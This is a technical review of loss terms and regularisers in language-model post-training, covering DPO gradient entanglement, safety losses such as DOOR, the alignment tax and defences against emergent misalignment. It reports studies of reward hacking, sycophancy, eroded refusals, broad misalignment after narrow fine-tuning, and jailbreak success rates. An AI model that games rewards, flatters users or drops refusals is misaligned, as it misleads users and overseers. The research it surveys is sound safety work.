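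Gradient regularisation also changed the balance between rewards whose weights stayed fixed. In the GSM8K experiments, a correct answer earned up to 2 points and several formatting rewards added up to 3. Without a regulariser, the 0.5-billion-parameter model came close to the maximum for formatting and lost some accuracy. With gradient regularisation, it was more accurate and scored slightly lower on formatting. Ackermann and colleagues describe the unregularised result as a kind of reward hacking. But formatting was worth more points than correctness, and lowering its weights might have had a similar effect.

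Ackermann and colleagues' theory supports their method only loosely. The proof assumes that a response is a point in continuous space, that the policy is a normal distribution around a central response, and that similar responses have similar true rewards. These assumptions don't hold straightforwardly for text. For example, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. They also acknowledge that a reward could have a broad, flat maximum that is wrong. Gradient regularisation might then encourage reward hacking, and a small gradient norm would wrongly suggest that the reward was accurate.

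### Moving the reference model

Ackermann and colleagues also tested a less drastic change to the KL penalty, *reference resets*, which replace the reference model with the current policy every few hundred steps. In theory, resets only weaken the penalty. By the closed form, if training converges before each reset, $k$ rounds with coefficient $\beta$ give the same best policy as training with the original reference and coefficient $\beta/k$.

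Ackermann and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, using one reward model for the training reward and a larger one in place of human judgement. Resetting the reference model raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed $\beta$ they tried matched this. After 1,200 steps, runs with and without resets had similar training rewards, but the larger reward model scored the summaries from the run with resets considerably higher. Lowering $\beta$ in stages while keeping the original reference recovered only part of the gain.

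Two objectives with the same optimum can produce quite different models when the reward is imperfect and training stops before reaching that optimum. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain from resets to flatter regions, because the gradient norm and the reward model's errors both fell toward the end of each round. Resets did not always help, though. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 82.5% without them and 82.0% with them.

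### Load-balancing terms in Beam

A regulariser can also stop being useful because the training data changes. Beam is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which most layers contain 256 separate subnetworks, called experts, and a small *router* chooses eight of them for each token. Without any correction, a router can send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest nearly idle. Reflection AI used three mechanisms to prevent this and keep the router stable during pretraining:

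- an auxiliary loss with a weight of 0.0005, which favours even use of the experts within each sequence of text
- a second auxiliary loss with a weight of 0.00001, which discourages extreme router scores
- a bias for each expert, which the training code adjusts directly to steer tokens away from busy experts

The bias works outside the loss, as AdamW's weight decay does. It affects which experts the router selects but not how much each selected expert contributes to the output. By the end of pretraining, the load was almost even, with the busiest expert handling 1.04 times an equal share on average.

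The next stage, *midtraining*, put much more weight on code, science and mathematics. Reflection AI observed that enforcing balance as before could hinder specialisation and lower the model's performance. The terms could conflict if experts specialised by subject. Each token goes to eight of 256 experts, so under an even load each expert handles about 3% of the tokens. If 32 experts specialised in code and shared a sequence of code evenly, each would process 25% of its tokens, eight times the even share. The balancing loss would penalise this, even if those experts were the best ones for code.

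Reflection AI therefore switched off both auxiliary losses and stopped updating the biases. The router's weights continued to train, and expert loads and routing probabilities remained stable. The report does not give midtraining scores with and without these changes, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Reflection AI made all three changes at once, so it is also unclear which of the mechanisms had been limiting the experts.

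## Preference losses whose parts pull on each other

DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Its loss is written as a single term, but the gradient has two parts, one for each response, and these can interfere with each other as separate loss terms do.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the loss from the closed form for the best policy under a reward and a KL penalty. In that formula the reward is $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that cancels in comparisons. They assume that people prefer one response to another with probability $\sigma$ of the difference in reward, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is then

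$$L=-\log\sigma(\beta m),\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

The quantity $m$ is the *margin*. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, $\log\pi_\theta(y_w)$ and $\log\pi_\theta(y_l)$. A step of gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

$$-\nabla L=\beta c\,(g_w-g_l),\qquad c=\sigma(-\beta m).$$

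The factor $c$ is 0.5 at the start, when the policy equals the reference, and falls to 0.05 once $\beta m$ reaches 3. Taken separately, the $g_w$ part would make the preferred response more likely and the $-g_l$ part would make the rejected one less likely. But the loss depends only on the margin, which can grow even while both responses become less likely.

### When both probabilities fall

Applying the first-order rule for gradient steps to each log-probability gives

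$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx\eta\beta c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx\eta\beta c\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big).$$

The preferred response gains probability only if $\|g_w\|^2$ exceeds the dot product $g_w \cdot g_l$, and the rejected one loses probability only if $\|g_l\|^2$ does. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) calls this dependence *gradient entanglement*. The dot product is often large because the two responses answer the same prompt and share many words.

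Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2 and their cosine is 0.8, so the dot product is 1.6. Up to the common factor $\eta\beta c$, the preferred response's log-probability changes by $1-1.6=-0.6$ and the rejected one's by $1.6-4=-2.4$. Both fall, but the margin grows by 1.8. If each response starts with a probability of 0.3 and the two log-probabilities fall by 0.15 and 0.6, the probabilities become 0.26 and 0.16. The total probability of all other responses rises from 0.40 to 0.58, although the loss contains no information about whether those responses are any good.

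The gradients of the two log-probabilities conflict when their cosine is positive, because the loss raises one log-probability and lowers the other. Their dot product can't exceed both squared lengths, so at most one response's probability moves the wrong way, and neither does if the gradients are equally long. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response often has the longer gradient, in which case the preferred response's probability can fall. If the preferred response's gradient is much longer, both probabilities can rise, which is worse when the rejected response is harmful.

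### A likelihood term and its window

An obvious remedy is to add a term that raises the preferred response's likelihood, $-\mu\log\pi_\theta(y_w)$. The term's weight relative to DPO's weight on that response is $\lambda=\mu/(\beta c)$, and the update becomes proportional to $(1+\lambda)g_w-g_l$. The table shows the effect in the same example.

| Relative strength $\lambda$ | Change in preferred | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
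|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | −2.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 0 | −1.44 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The preferred response becomes more likely only if $\lambda$, the weight on the term that trains the model to write it, is above 0.6. The rejected response becomes less likely only if $\lambda$ is below 1.5, because a larger weight also raises the probability of text similar to the preferred response, including the rejected one.

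In general, $1+\lambda$ must lie between $\rho\,\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$ and $\|g_l\|/(\rho\,\|g_w\|)$, where $\rho$ is the cosine. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this range the *disentanglement band* in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*. (Wei Chen is not the Chen of RACO.) The band narrows as the responses become more alike. With a cosine of 0.95 instead of 0.8, $\lambda$ must be between 0.9 and 1.11.

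With a fixed weight $\mu$, $\lambda$ rises as the margin grows, because $c$ shrinks. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes RPO, which adds a likelihood term divided by the response's length, so for a 100-token response a weight of 1 amounts to $\mu=0.01$. With $\beta=0.1$, $\lambda$ starts at 0.2, and both probabilities fall at first. If the gradients stayed the same, $\lambda$ would enter the window when $\beta m$ reached 1.6 and leave it at 2.6, after which both probabilities would rise. At $\beta m=5$, the likelihood term would be about 15 times as strong as DPO's push on the preferred response, and training would have become mostly supervised fine-tuning.

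CPO, as Chen and colleagues write it, does not divide by length. With $\beta=0.1$ and a weight of 1, $\lambda$ is always above 10, far outside the window in the example. They found that CPO often reached or exceeded the top of the band, and that both responses then became more likely.

DPOP applies its extra penalty only while the preferred response is less likely than under the reference model. Developers commonly give this penalty a weight of 50, which would be much too strong if the penalty were always on. In the example, the preferred response would gain probability on steps with the penalty and lose it on steps without, so its probability would hover around the reference value. The effective $\lambda$, averaged over those steps, would be 0.6, the bottom of the window, and the rejected response would keep getting less likely. Switching the penalty on and off therefore reduces the need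 to tune its weight, provided that single steps are small.

### Tests on summaries and sentiment labels

Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and nine other preference losses. DPO made both the preferred and rejected summaries less likely. The four losses with an explicit likelihood term or penalty, including CPO and DPOP, made the preferred summaries more likely. SPPO, which gives each response its own target, made the preferred summaries more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

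To test the effect of shared words, they fine-tuned GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets and varied the wording of the labels. When the labels were just "Positive" and "Negative", DPO raised the probability of the correct one. When both labels continued with "sentiment", the correct response became less likely, and it fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients of the contrasting words had a negative dot product, while those of some identical words had cosine similarities close to 1. Shared words that carry no information about the preference can therefore cause most of the entanglement.

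However, the measured gradients satisfied both conditions in the two experiments with added words, so the preferred response should have gained probability, but it did not. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. Another possible explanation is that "Positive sentiment" is the preferred response for cheerful tweets and the rejected one for gloomy tweets, so updates on other examples lower the probability of the same text. The conditions don't account for this effect because they cover only one pair at a time.

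### Where the lost probability goes

If both responses in a pair become less likely, other responses become more likely. To find out which ones, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained models on a single prompt with one-word responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained.

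Yuan and colleagues proved that DPO raises the preferred response when the responses are single words, but their proof assumes that only the model's last layer changes. Razin and colleagues also let the internal state that feeds this layer change. Suppose one direction in that state represents agreement, and the output weights along it are 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state by $-1-(-2)=1$ along this direction. This lowers the raw score of "No" by 1 and of "Never" by 2, and raises that of "Yes" by 1.

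The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on the SORRY-Bench test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

They use a score to predict which pairs will cause this, and it has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition for the preferred response. The score is the dot product of the two responses' summed internal states, minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the drop in refusals and worked better than adding a supervised term to the loss. Such a term can stop the preferred response's probability from falling, but it leaves the misleading pairs in the data.

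### Losses that adjust the balance during training

Chen and colleagues show that all these losses move the model along the same two gradients and differ only in the weights they give them. DPO always weights the two equally. A loss that treats each response separately can change the ratio as training proceeds. One example is DIL-BCE:

$$L=-\log\sigma(u_w)-\log\sigma(-u_l),\qquad u=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

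The weights on $g_w$ and $g_l$ are $\sigma(-u_w)$ and $\sigma(u_l)$. Both start at 0.5, so in the running example both responses lose probability at first, as under DPO. But as the rejected response becomes less likely, its weight shrinks. By the time its log-probability has fallen by about 0.7 and the preferred response's by about 0.1, the weight on $g_w$ is 1.6 times the weight on $g_l$, and the preferred response stops losing probability.

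If the gradients stay the same, the ratio then remains in the window. At the lower edge, only the rejected response is still falling, which reduces its weight and raises the ratio. At the upper edge, only the preferred response is still rising, which reduces its weight and lowers the ratio. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' measurements, in which DIL-BCE stayed well inside the band. But real gradients change, and DDRO, another loss with separate terms, left the band on Pythia-2.8B.

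The paper also proposes *reward calibration*, which can be added to any of these losses. It estimates the two gradient lengths from the output layer and rescales the weights so that their ratio equals $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. In the example, it would multiply the weight on $g_w$ by 1.41 and the weight on $g_l$ by 0.71. The preferred response would then gain 0.28 and the rejected one would lose 0.57, so the margin would grow less than half as fast as under DPO.

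Chen and colleagues tested calibration with seven losses on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In 12 of the 14 comparisons, the average over six benchmarks changed by between −0.05 and 1.33 points. The two exceptions were on Mistral-7B, where DPO rose from 24.3 to 36.4 and DDRO from 16.5 to 36.3. I would not take the DPO result as typical. The uncalibrated DPO model matched the failed DDRO model to the second decimal on three benchmarks, yet did as well on school mathematics as the models that had not failed. This looks more like an evaluation error than a broken model. Calibration seemed to help more with open-ended answers, where a language model judge preferred a calibrated Pythia-2.8B to its DPO baseline 70.6% of the time.

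### Separate terms for refusing and unlearning

In safety training, developers want refusals to be likely in absolute terms, and a large margin does not guarantee that. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, therefore replace DPO with a sum of two terms, which they call DOOR. For a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y_s$ and a harmful response $y_h$, the loss is

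$$L=-\log\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x,\,y_h^{<k})\;-\;\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta u_h).$$

Here $u_h$ is the same log-ratio as in DIL-BCE, computed for the harmful response. The first term is a supervised loss that trains the model to refuse after the opening of a harmful answer, $y_h^{<k}$, cut off at a random point, so that the model learns to stop partway. The second term is an *unlearning* loss that makes the complete harmful answer less likely.

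The weight on the refusal's gradient is always 1 here, whereas under DPO it shrinks as the margin grows. With $\beta=0.5$, the value Zhao and colleagues use, a margin of 10 reduces $c$ to 0.007. The margin can reach 10 when the harmful answer's log-probability falls by 12 and the refusal's falls by 2, so DPO can almost stop training on a pair even though the refusal has become less likely. In their measurements, DPO made refusals after a harmful opening less likely than in the original model.

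In DOOR, the weight on the harmful answer starts at 1 and shrinks as that answer becomes less likely. With the running example's gradients for the refusal and the harmful answer, the harmful answer's probability stops falling at one sixteenth of its original value. At that point, its weight is 0.4 and the ratio has reached the top of the window. The refusal's probability would keep rising.

A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the words that matter most in a refusal, such as "cannot". It finds these words by comparing the reference model with a safer one, and Zhao and colleagues suggest using a model trained with DPO as the safer one. With their settings, a word counts double if the safer model makes it 32 times as likely as the reference model does.

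They trained Llama-3-8B on 400 harmful requests and 400 ordinary instructions, and added a supervised term on the ordinary ones to preserve general ability. The table gives, as percentages, the success rates of three kinds of attack, accuracy on the common-sense test HellaSwag, and the share of safe XSTest prompts the model refused.

| Training | Attacker begins the answer | Automatically searched text | Gradual conversation | HellaSwag | Safe prompts refused |
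|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 30.7 | 52.1 | 57.7 | 40.9 |
| Supervised refusals | 7.1 | 14.3 | 51.1 | 56.4 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 52.1 | 56.4 | 45.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 48.9 | 56.5 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 44.7 | 57.3 | 44.0 |
| Representation rerouting | 33.8 | 4.5 | 21.3 | 57.4 | 40.4 |

DOOR resisted all three attacks better than DPO. But supervised training on refusals alone achieved nearly all of the improvement against attacks that write the start of the model's answer, which are the attacks most like the training data. The unlearning term helped more against attack text found by search, cutting the success rate from 14.3% to 9.3%. That text was optimised against the original model, though, and text optimised against each trained model might succeed more often. The conversation test had only 94 examples, and DOOR's advantage over DPO was three conversations.

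The effects on capability were small for Llama and larger for Gemma-2-2B, whose HellaSwag accuracy fell from 53.6% to 50.4% with DOOR and to 47.8% with DPO. Representation rerouting, which changes a model's internal representations of harmful content, resisted two of the three attacks in the table much better than DOOR did. It used different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

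### Repairing DPO or replacing it

The argument for repairing DPO is that it already learns useful information from comparisons, so a likelihood term need only correct the balance between DPO's two parts. Zhao and colleagues' results do not rule this out, because they did not test DPO with a likelihood term. The strongest version of their method may even rely on a DPO model to choose its word weights.

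Replacing DPO makes more sense when the developer has a separate goal for each response, as with refusals and harmful answers. Also, DPO's gradient shrinks during training, so a likelihood term with a fixed weight tends to dominate the updates in a long enough run, which effectively replaces DPO.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 variants by training 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics, with five runs of each. No variant was significantly better than DPO after correction for the number of comparisons. The highest-scoring variant was ORPO, which adds a term comparing the odds of the two responses to ordinary supervised training on the preferred one. It scored 53.9%, compared with 49.8% for DPO. This gain could be real, since the correction is strict for only five runs. But supervised fine-tuning alone reached 54.4%, so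 the supervised term in ORPO may account for the whole gain. This isn't certain, because the supervised runs used reference solutions while the preference pairs came from the model's own answers.

The ranking also changed with model size. SimPO, which drops the reference model and divides each log-probability by the response's length, was the worst variant at 1.5 billion parameters, with 38.2%. It was the best method at seven billion, with 85.8%, compared with 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for supervised fine-tuning. A likelihood term that helps a small model may therefore be unnecessary in a larger one.

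Some repairs address a different fault, which arises when people always prefer the same response in a pair. DPO can then keep lowering its loss by increasing the margin without limit, and the KL penalty that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO no longer restrains the policy. *SLIME* (2026) describes IPO as a remedy for this. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one whose target margin is $1/(2\beta)$, or 5 when $\beta=0.1$. But IPO still weights the two gradients equally, so it doesn't address entanglement.

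Two comparisons disagree about ORPO's safety. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics with six objectives, with unsafe answers among the rejected responses. Attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time on average after ORPO, 8.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 9.1% after DPO. At the largest training budget, however, ORPO's accuracy was 60.0%, while another method reached 73.5% with nearly the same attack success rate. On the other three datasets, the differences in attack success rate were within the margins of error.

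In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) instead found that ORPO was the least safe of four alignment methods and that its safety dropped sharply on unfamiliar data. DPO and PPO were the safest.

The two experiments measure different things. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested how much of a model's existing tendency to refuse harmful requests remained after training on another task. Janiak and colleagues used preference data to teach safety to a LLaMA-7B model that had only had instruction training. A likelihood term that keeps the model close to acceptable answers may help preserve refusals without being a good way to teach them.

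## Terms added to preserve existing abilities or safety

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it worse at ordinary tasks, and later training on ordinary tasks can weaken the refusals. To prevent either problem, developers can add a *preservation term* to the loss, whose only purpose is to maintain something the model already does.

Researchers call the drop in general ability after safety training the *alignment tax*. *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (Alami, Almansoori and colleagues, 2025) trained Falcon 11B on pairs of safe and less safe responses. The model's safety score rose from 57.64% to 99.90%, but its general abilities declined, especially in mathematics. OpenAI saw a similar drop on reading benchmarks with InstructGPT and added a pretraining term to preserve existing abilities.

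Fine-tuning can also erode safety. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on a small amount of data, even harmless data, can make a model less likely to refuse. *Emergent misalignment* is a broader failure in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions.

### Forgetting without a conflict

A model can lose an old ability even when the old and new goals are compatible. Suppose a model has two parameters, $x$ and $y$. The loss for its old ability is $x^2/2$, the loss for a new task is $(x+y-1)^2/2$, and training starts at $x=y=0$. Both losses are zero at $x=0$, $y=1$, so the goals are compatible. But gradient descent on the new loss alone moves $x$ and $y$ equally and stops when each is 0.5, which raises the old loss from 0 to 0.125. Adding the old loss to the objective, with any positive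 weight, leads to $x=0$, $y=1$ instead.

Now suppose the model has another old ability, with loss $y^2/2$, which the preservation term does not cover. Training on the new task alone raises this loss to 0.125. Protecting only the first ability raises it to 0.5, because all the change now has to happen in $y$. Protecting both abilities creates a conflict, since no values of $x$ and $y$ make all three losses zero. A preservation term protects only what its data represent, and it can increase the damage to anything else.

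### The main forms of protection

The simplest method is to mix old data into the new training set. A KL penalty instead compares the model's probabilities with those of the frozen starting model, $\pi_0$, on a set of prompts chosen to represent the behaviour worth keeping. The two methods can be equivalent. If $\pi_0$ itself wrote the old responses, the average loss on them is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}[-\log\pi_\theta(y)]=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)+\text{constant},$$

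so mixing them in amounts to a forward KL penalty. If people or another model wrote the responses, the model also learns the habits of those writers.

Another kind of penalty discourages changes in the model's internal activations on chosen text. *Gradient projection* instead removes from each new gradient the part that lies along the gradient of the old loss, without adding a term to the loss. In the two-parameter example, the old loss has no gradient at the start, so projection removes nothing. With a step size of 0.1, $x$ reaches 0.18 after two steps. If the algorithm then recomputes the old loss's gradient and begins projecting, $x$ stays at 0.18 while $y$ rises to 0.82, and the old loss ends at 0.016. Adding the old loss would bring $x$ back to zero, but projection only prevents further damage.

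### Seven methods on two narrow tasks

In 2025, researchers compared seven methods for teaching a model a narrow task without causing unwanted behaviour elsewhere. They trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice, and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to try to keep it well behaved on all other subjects.

They also trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user proposed an answer, always a correct one, and asked for confirmation. The model learned the mathematics but also became sycophantic, confirming users' wrong answers even on problems it could solve. The alignment data for this task showed an assistant correcting false claims about capital cities.

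The researchers tested seven methods: mixing in the alignment data, penalizing KL divergence on those data, matching internal activations on them, projecting gradients, adding a DPO loss, and restricting *LoRA* adapters in two different ways. LoRA adapters are small sets of extra weights that developers train in place of the full model. For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers varied the strength and plotted performance on the task against alignment outside it.

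Every method involved a trade-off between task performance and preventing the unwanted behaviour. Mixing in the alignment data did not prevent the behaviour unless the data was given enough weight to lower task performance. The KL penalty gave a better trade-off than the more elaborate methods. One of the LoRA methods had little effect, and the other did poorly against sycophancy, where the results also varied widely between runs.

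The KL penalty may have outperformed mixing partly because the data was poor. The helpful and harmless answers did not come from Qwen, and some were good only compared with a worse alternative. Mixing trains the model to copy these answers, while the penalty uses the original model's probabilities. Mixing worked better with a more varied set of safety examples.

The subject of the alignment data also mattered, since only examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on those problems. In a simpler experiment, a model learned a rule for assigning colours to points, and each prompt contained a trigger word from one of several categories. Reversing the rule for one category destroyed the model's accuracy on all the others. Adding examples with one trigger word from another category restored accuracy for that word but barely helped elsewhere. When the added examples used five words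 from that category, accuracy also improved somewhat on categories they did not include.

### Regularisers against emergent misalignment

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models need a defence that blocks broad misbehaviour without blocking legitimate learning. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared several candidates in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four narrow datasets: insecure code, bad legal advice, bad medical advice and bad security advice. The first two columns of the table are averages over these datasets, calculated from the paper's results. "Narrow task" is the share of answers within the training subject that were misaligned, so a high figure means the model learned what the data taught.

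The last two columns show accuracy on harmless tasks. One is algebra in which the usual symbols have swapped meanings, and the other is answering questions in Faroese. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Broad misalignment | Narrow task | Swapped symbols | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 18.8 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 0.3 | 44.6 |
| Matching activations | 18.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
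| Persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 35.3 | 48.8 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 35.6 | 43.0 |
| Random general data mixed in | 2.2 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| Selected general data mixed in | 1.0 | 36.3 | 35.7 | 40.3 |

The KL penalty blocked most of the broad misalignment, but it also halved learning of the narrow task and prevented the model from learning the swapped symbols. Unlike the penalty in the seven-method comparison, it applied to the fine-tuning data, so it penalized the changes that fine-tuning was meant to produce.

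Even so, the loss as written should have allowed the model to learn the swapped symbols. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of one in a million. With the coefficient of 0.1 that Kaczér and colleagues used, the combined loss is lowest when the trained model gives that token a probability of 0.69 or 0.91, depending on the direction of the KL divergence. Training may have stopped well before reaching this optimum, or the code may have scaled the penalty differently from the main loss.

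The persona vector and the inoculation prompt both push the model toward "evil" behaviour during training, the vector through the model's activations and the prompt through its instructions, so the weights don't have to change as much in that direction. The vector worked well in supervised training but badly in reinforcement learning. On school mathematics, GRPO alone raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. Adding the vector at the strength used in the table reduced accuracy to 38.3%. GRPO reached 87.7% with a KL penalty and 91.3% with general data mixed in.

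Mixing in selected data gave the best balance, even though the added examples made up only 5% of the fine-tuning data. Kaczér and colleagues chose ordinary question-and-answer pairs to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. They then removed refusals, which had made the model's answers less coherent. Even then, about 13% of its general answers were incoherent, compared with 18% without any defence and 1% with the KL penalty. Incoherent answers do not count as misaligned, so the misalignment rates alone make the mixing methods look better than they are.

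Other measurement problems make small differences in such tables unreliable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the usual misalignment score changes with the choice of judge or threshold, even for the same answers. Kaczér and colleagues rescored some of their results with a stronger judge, and the ranking of methods stayed the same. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in response length explained most of the effect when a few aligned examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once. Comparisons of mixed-in data therefore need to control for length as well as content.

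### Penalising selected features

Matching activations had almost no effect, good or bad, in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, had much more success by penalising changes in only 20 internal features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They looked for features that changed when the model became misaligned, then kept those that could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. Their penalty is the square of any change from the original model's activations in the harmful direction, and changes in the other direction are not penalised.

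After fine-tuning on bad financial advice, the model gave misaligned answers to 40% of general prompts. A penalty weight of 1,000 reduced this to 21%, and a weight of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. At a weight of 13,000, averaged over six subjects, the penalty cut misalignment by 93%, raised the share of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points and lowered performance on the narrow task by a relative 4.1%. The penalty had a better trade-off than a KL penalty, persona vectors or inoculation prompts.

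These results come from one pass through the data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even at high penalty weights. Freezing the layers after the penalised one did not prevent this, but restoring the original activations at that layer while the model generated its answers removed the misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that training had shifted the misalignment to other features in the same layer, much as the change in the two-parameter example moved from $x$ to $y$. Adding the newly identified features to the penalty kept misalignment lower.

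### Orthogonal gradient projection

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use gradient projection against the alignment tax. Their method, OGPSA, estimates which directions matter for general ability from 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. It computes a gradient $g_1$ on a small batch of the first kind and $g_2$ on a batch of the second. It scales $g_1$ to length 1 to get $u_1$, subtracts from $g_2$ its component along $u_1$, and scales the remainder to get $u_2$. At every training step, it then replaces the safety gradient $g$ with

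$$\tilde g=g-(g\cdot u_1)\,u_1-(g\cdot u_2)\,u_2.$$

A step along $\tilde g$ leaves both reference losses unchanged to first order. Unlike PCGrad, OGPSA projects even when the gradients don't conflict, so it also removes parts of the safety update that would have improved general ability.

The algorithm recomputes the directions $u_1$ and $u_2$ every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning (about eight times per run) and every five steps in DPO (about 16 times). Projection helped little without these updates. After supervised safety training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy on the instruction-following test IFEval was 57.3% without projection, 58.0% with directions computed only once and 63.0% with regular updates.

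Sun and colleagues trained two models on 10,000 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal as the target answer. The table shows results for supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. WildChat measures refusals of toxic requests, StrongReject measures resistance to attacks, and SimpleQA and MMLU test knowledge. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Model and training | WildChat | StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA |
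|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 15.8 | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 1.9 |
| Safety training | 59.4 | 99.9 | 43.3 | 69.0 | 0.3 |
| With general data mixed in | 17.6 | 75.7 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 4.1 |
| With OGPSA | 45.8 | 94.5 | 57.7 | 70.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 16.0 | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 3.3 |
| Safety training | 65.8 | 95.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 | 0.5 |
| With general data mixed in | 35.2 | 73.2 | 56.9 | 70.9 | 3.5 |
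| With OGPSA | 63.6 | 97.1 | 64.0 | 70.6 | 3.0 |

On Qwen, OGPSA restored nearly all of the lost instruction-following with almost no loss of safety, though MMLU fell slightly further. On Llama, it recovered about 60% of the IFEval loss but reduced some of the safety gain.

OGPSA raised the paper's headline figure, the average relative change over ten benchmarks, from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 percentage points gained on Qwen and for more than the whole gain on Llama, because its starting scores are so low that a change of one or two points is a large relative change.

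The comparison with mixing in general data is also limited, because Sun and colleagues tested only one mixture, with 10,000 general examples. In supervised fine-tuning, these raised the number of input tokens from 4.0 million to 25.2 million, so about 84% of the tokens came from general text. A smaller share might have kept more of the safety gain. OGPSA was faster than mixing, taking 2 hours 56 minutes rather than 4 hours 5 minutes, while safety training alone took 1 hour 49 minutes.

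### How much of the tax is forgetting

Sun and colleagues attribute part of the alignment tax to forgetting, in which safety updates disturb directions that earlier abilities depend on. The other possible cause that matters most in practice is a real conflict between safety and ability, because no training method could remove it.

There is good evidence that much of the measured tax is avoidable. The capability benchmarks mostly contain harmless questions, which a model can answer without helping with harmful ones. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen with DPO alone, OGPSA improved eight of the ten scores, including all four for safety, and lowered the other two by less than a point. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* reports that training only the attention heads with little measured conflict gave the same safety gains as training an equal number of parameters in high-conflict heads,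 but reduced ability much less.

However, an avoidable loss may not be forgetting, because a model that has seen 10,000 refusals in a row may start to decline ordinary questions whose answers it still knows. The safety tests would not reveal this, because they include only harmful prompts and reward refusals. With only school mathematics problems as the reference data for the projection, SimpleQA accuracy after supervised fine-tuning was 3.4%, compared with 1.2% with only helpful answers and 0.8% without projection. Mathematics problems share little knowledge with SimpleQA's factual questions, but both call for a direct answer, so the projection may have preserved the model's tendency to answer.

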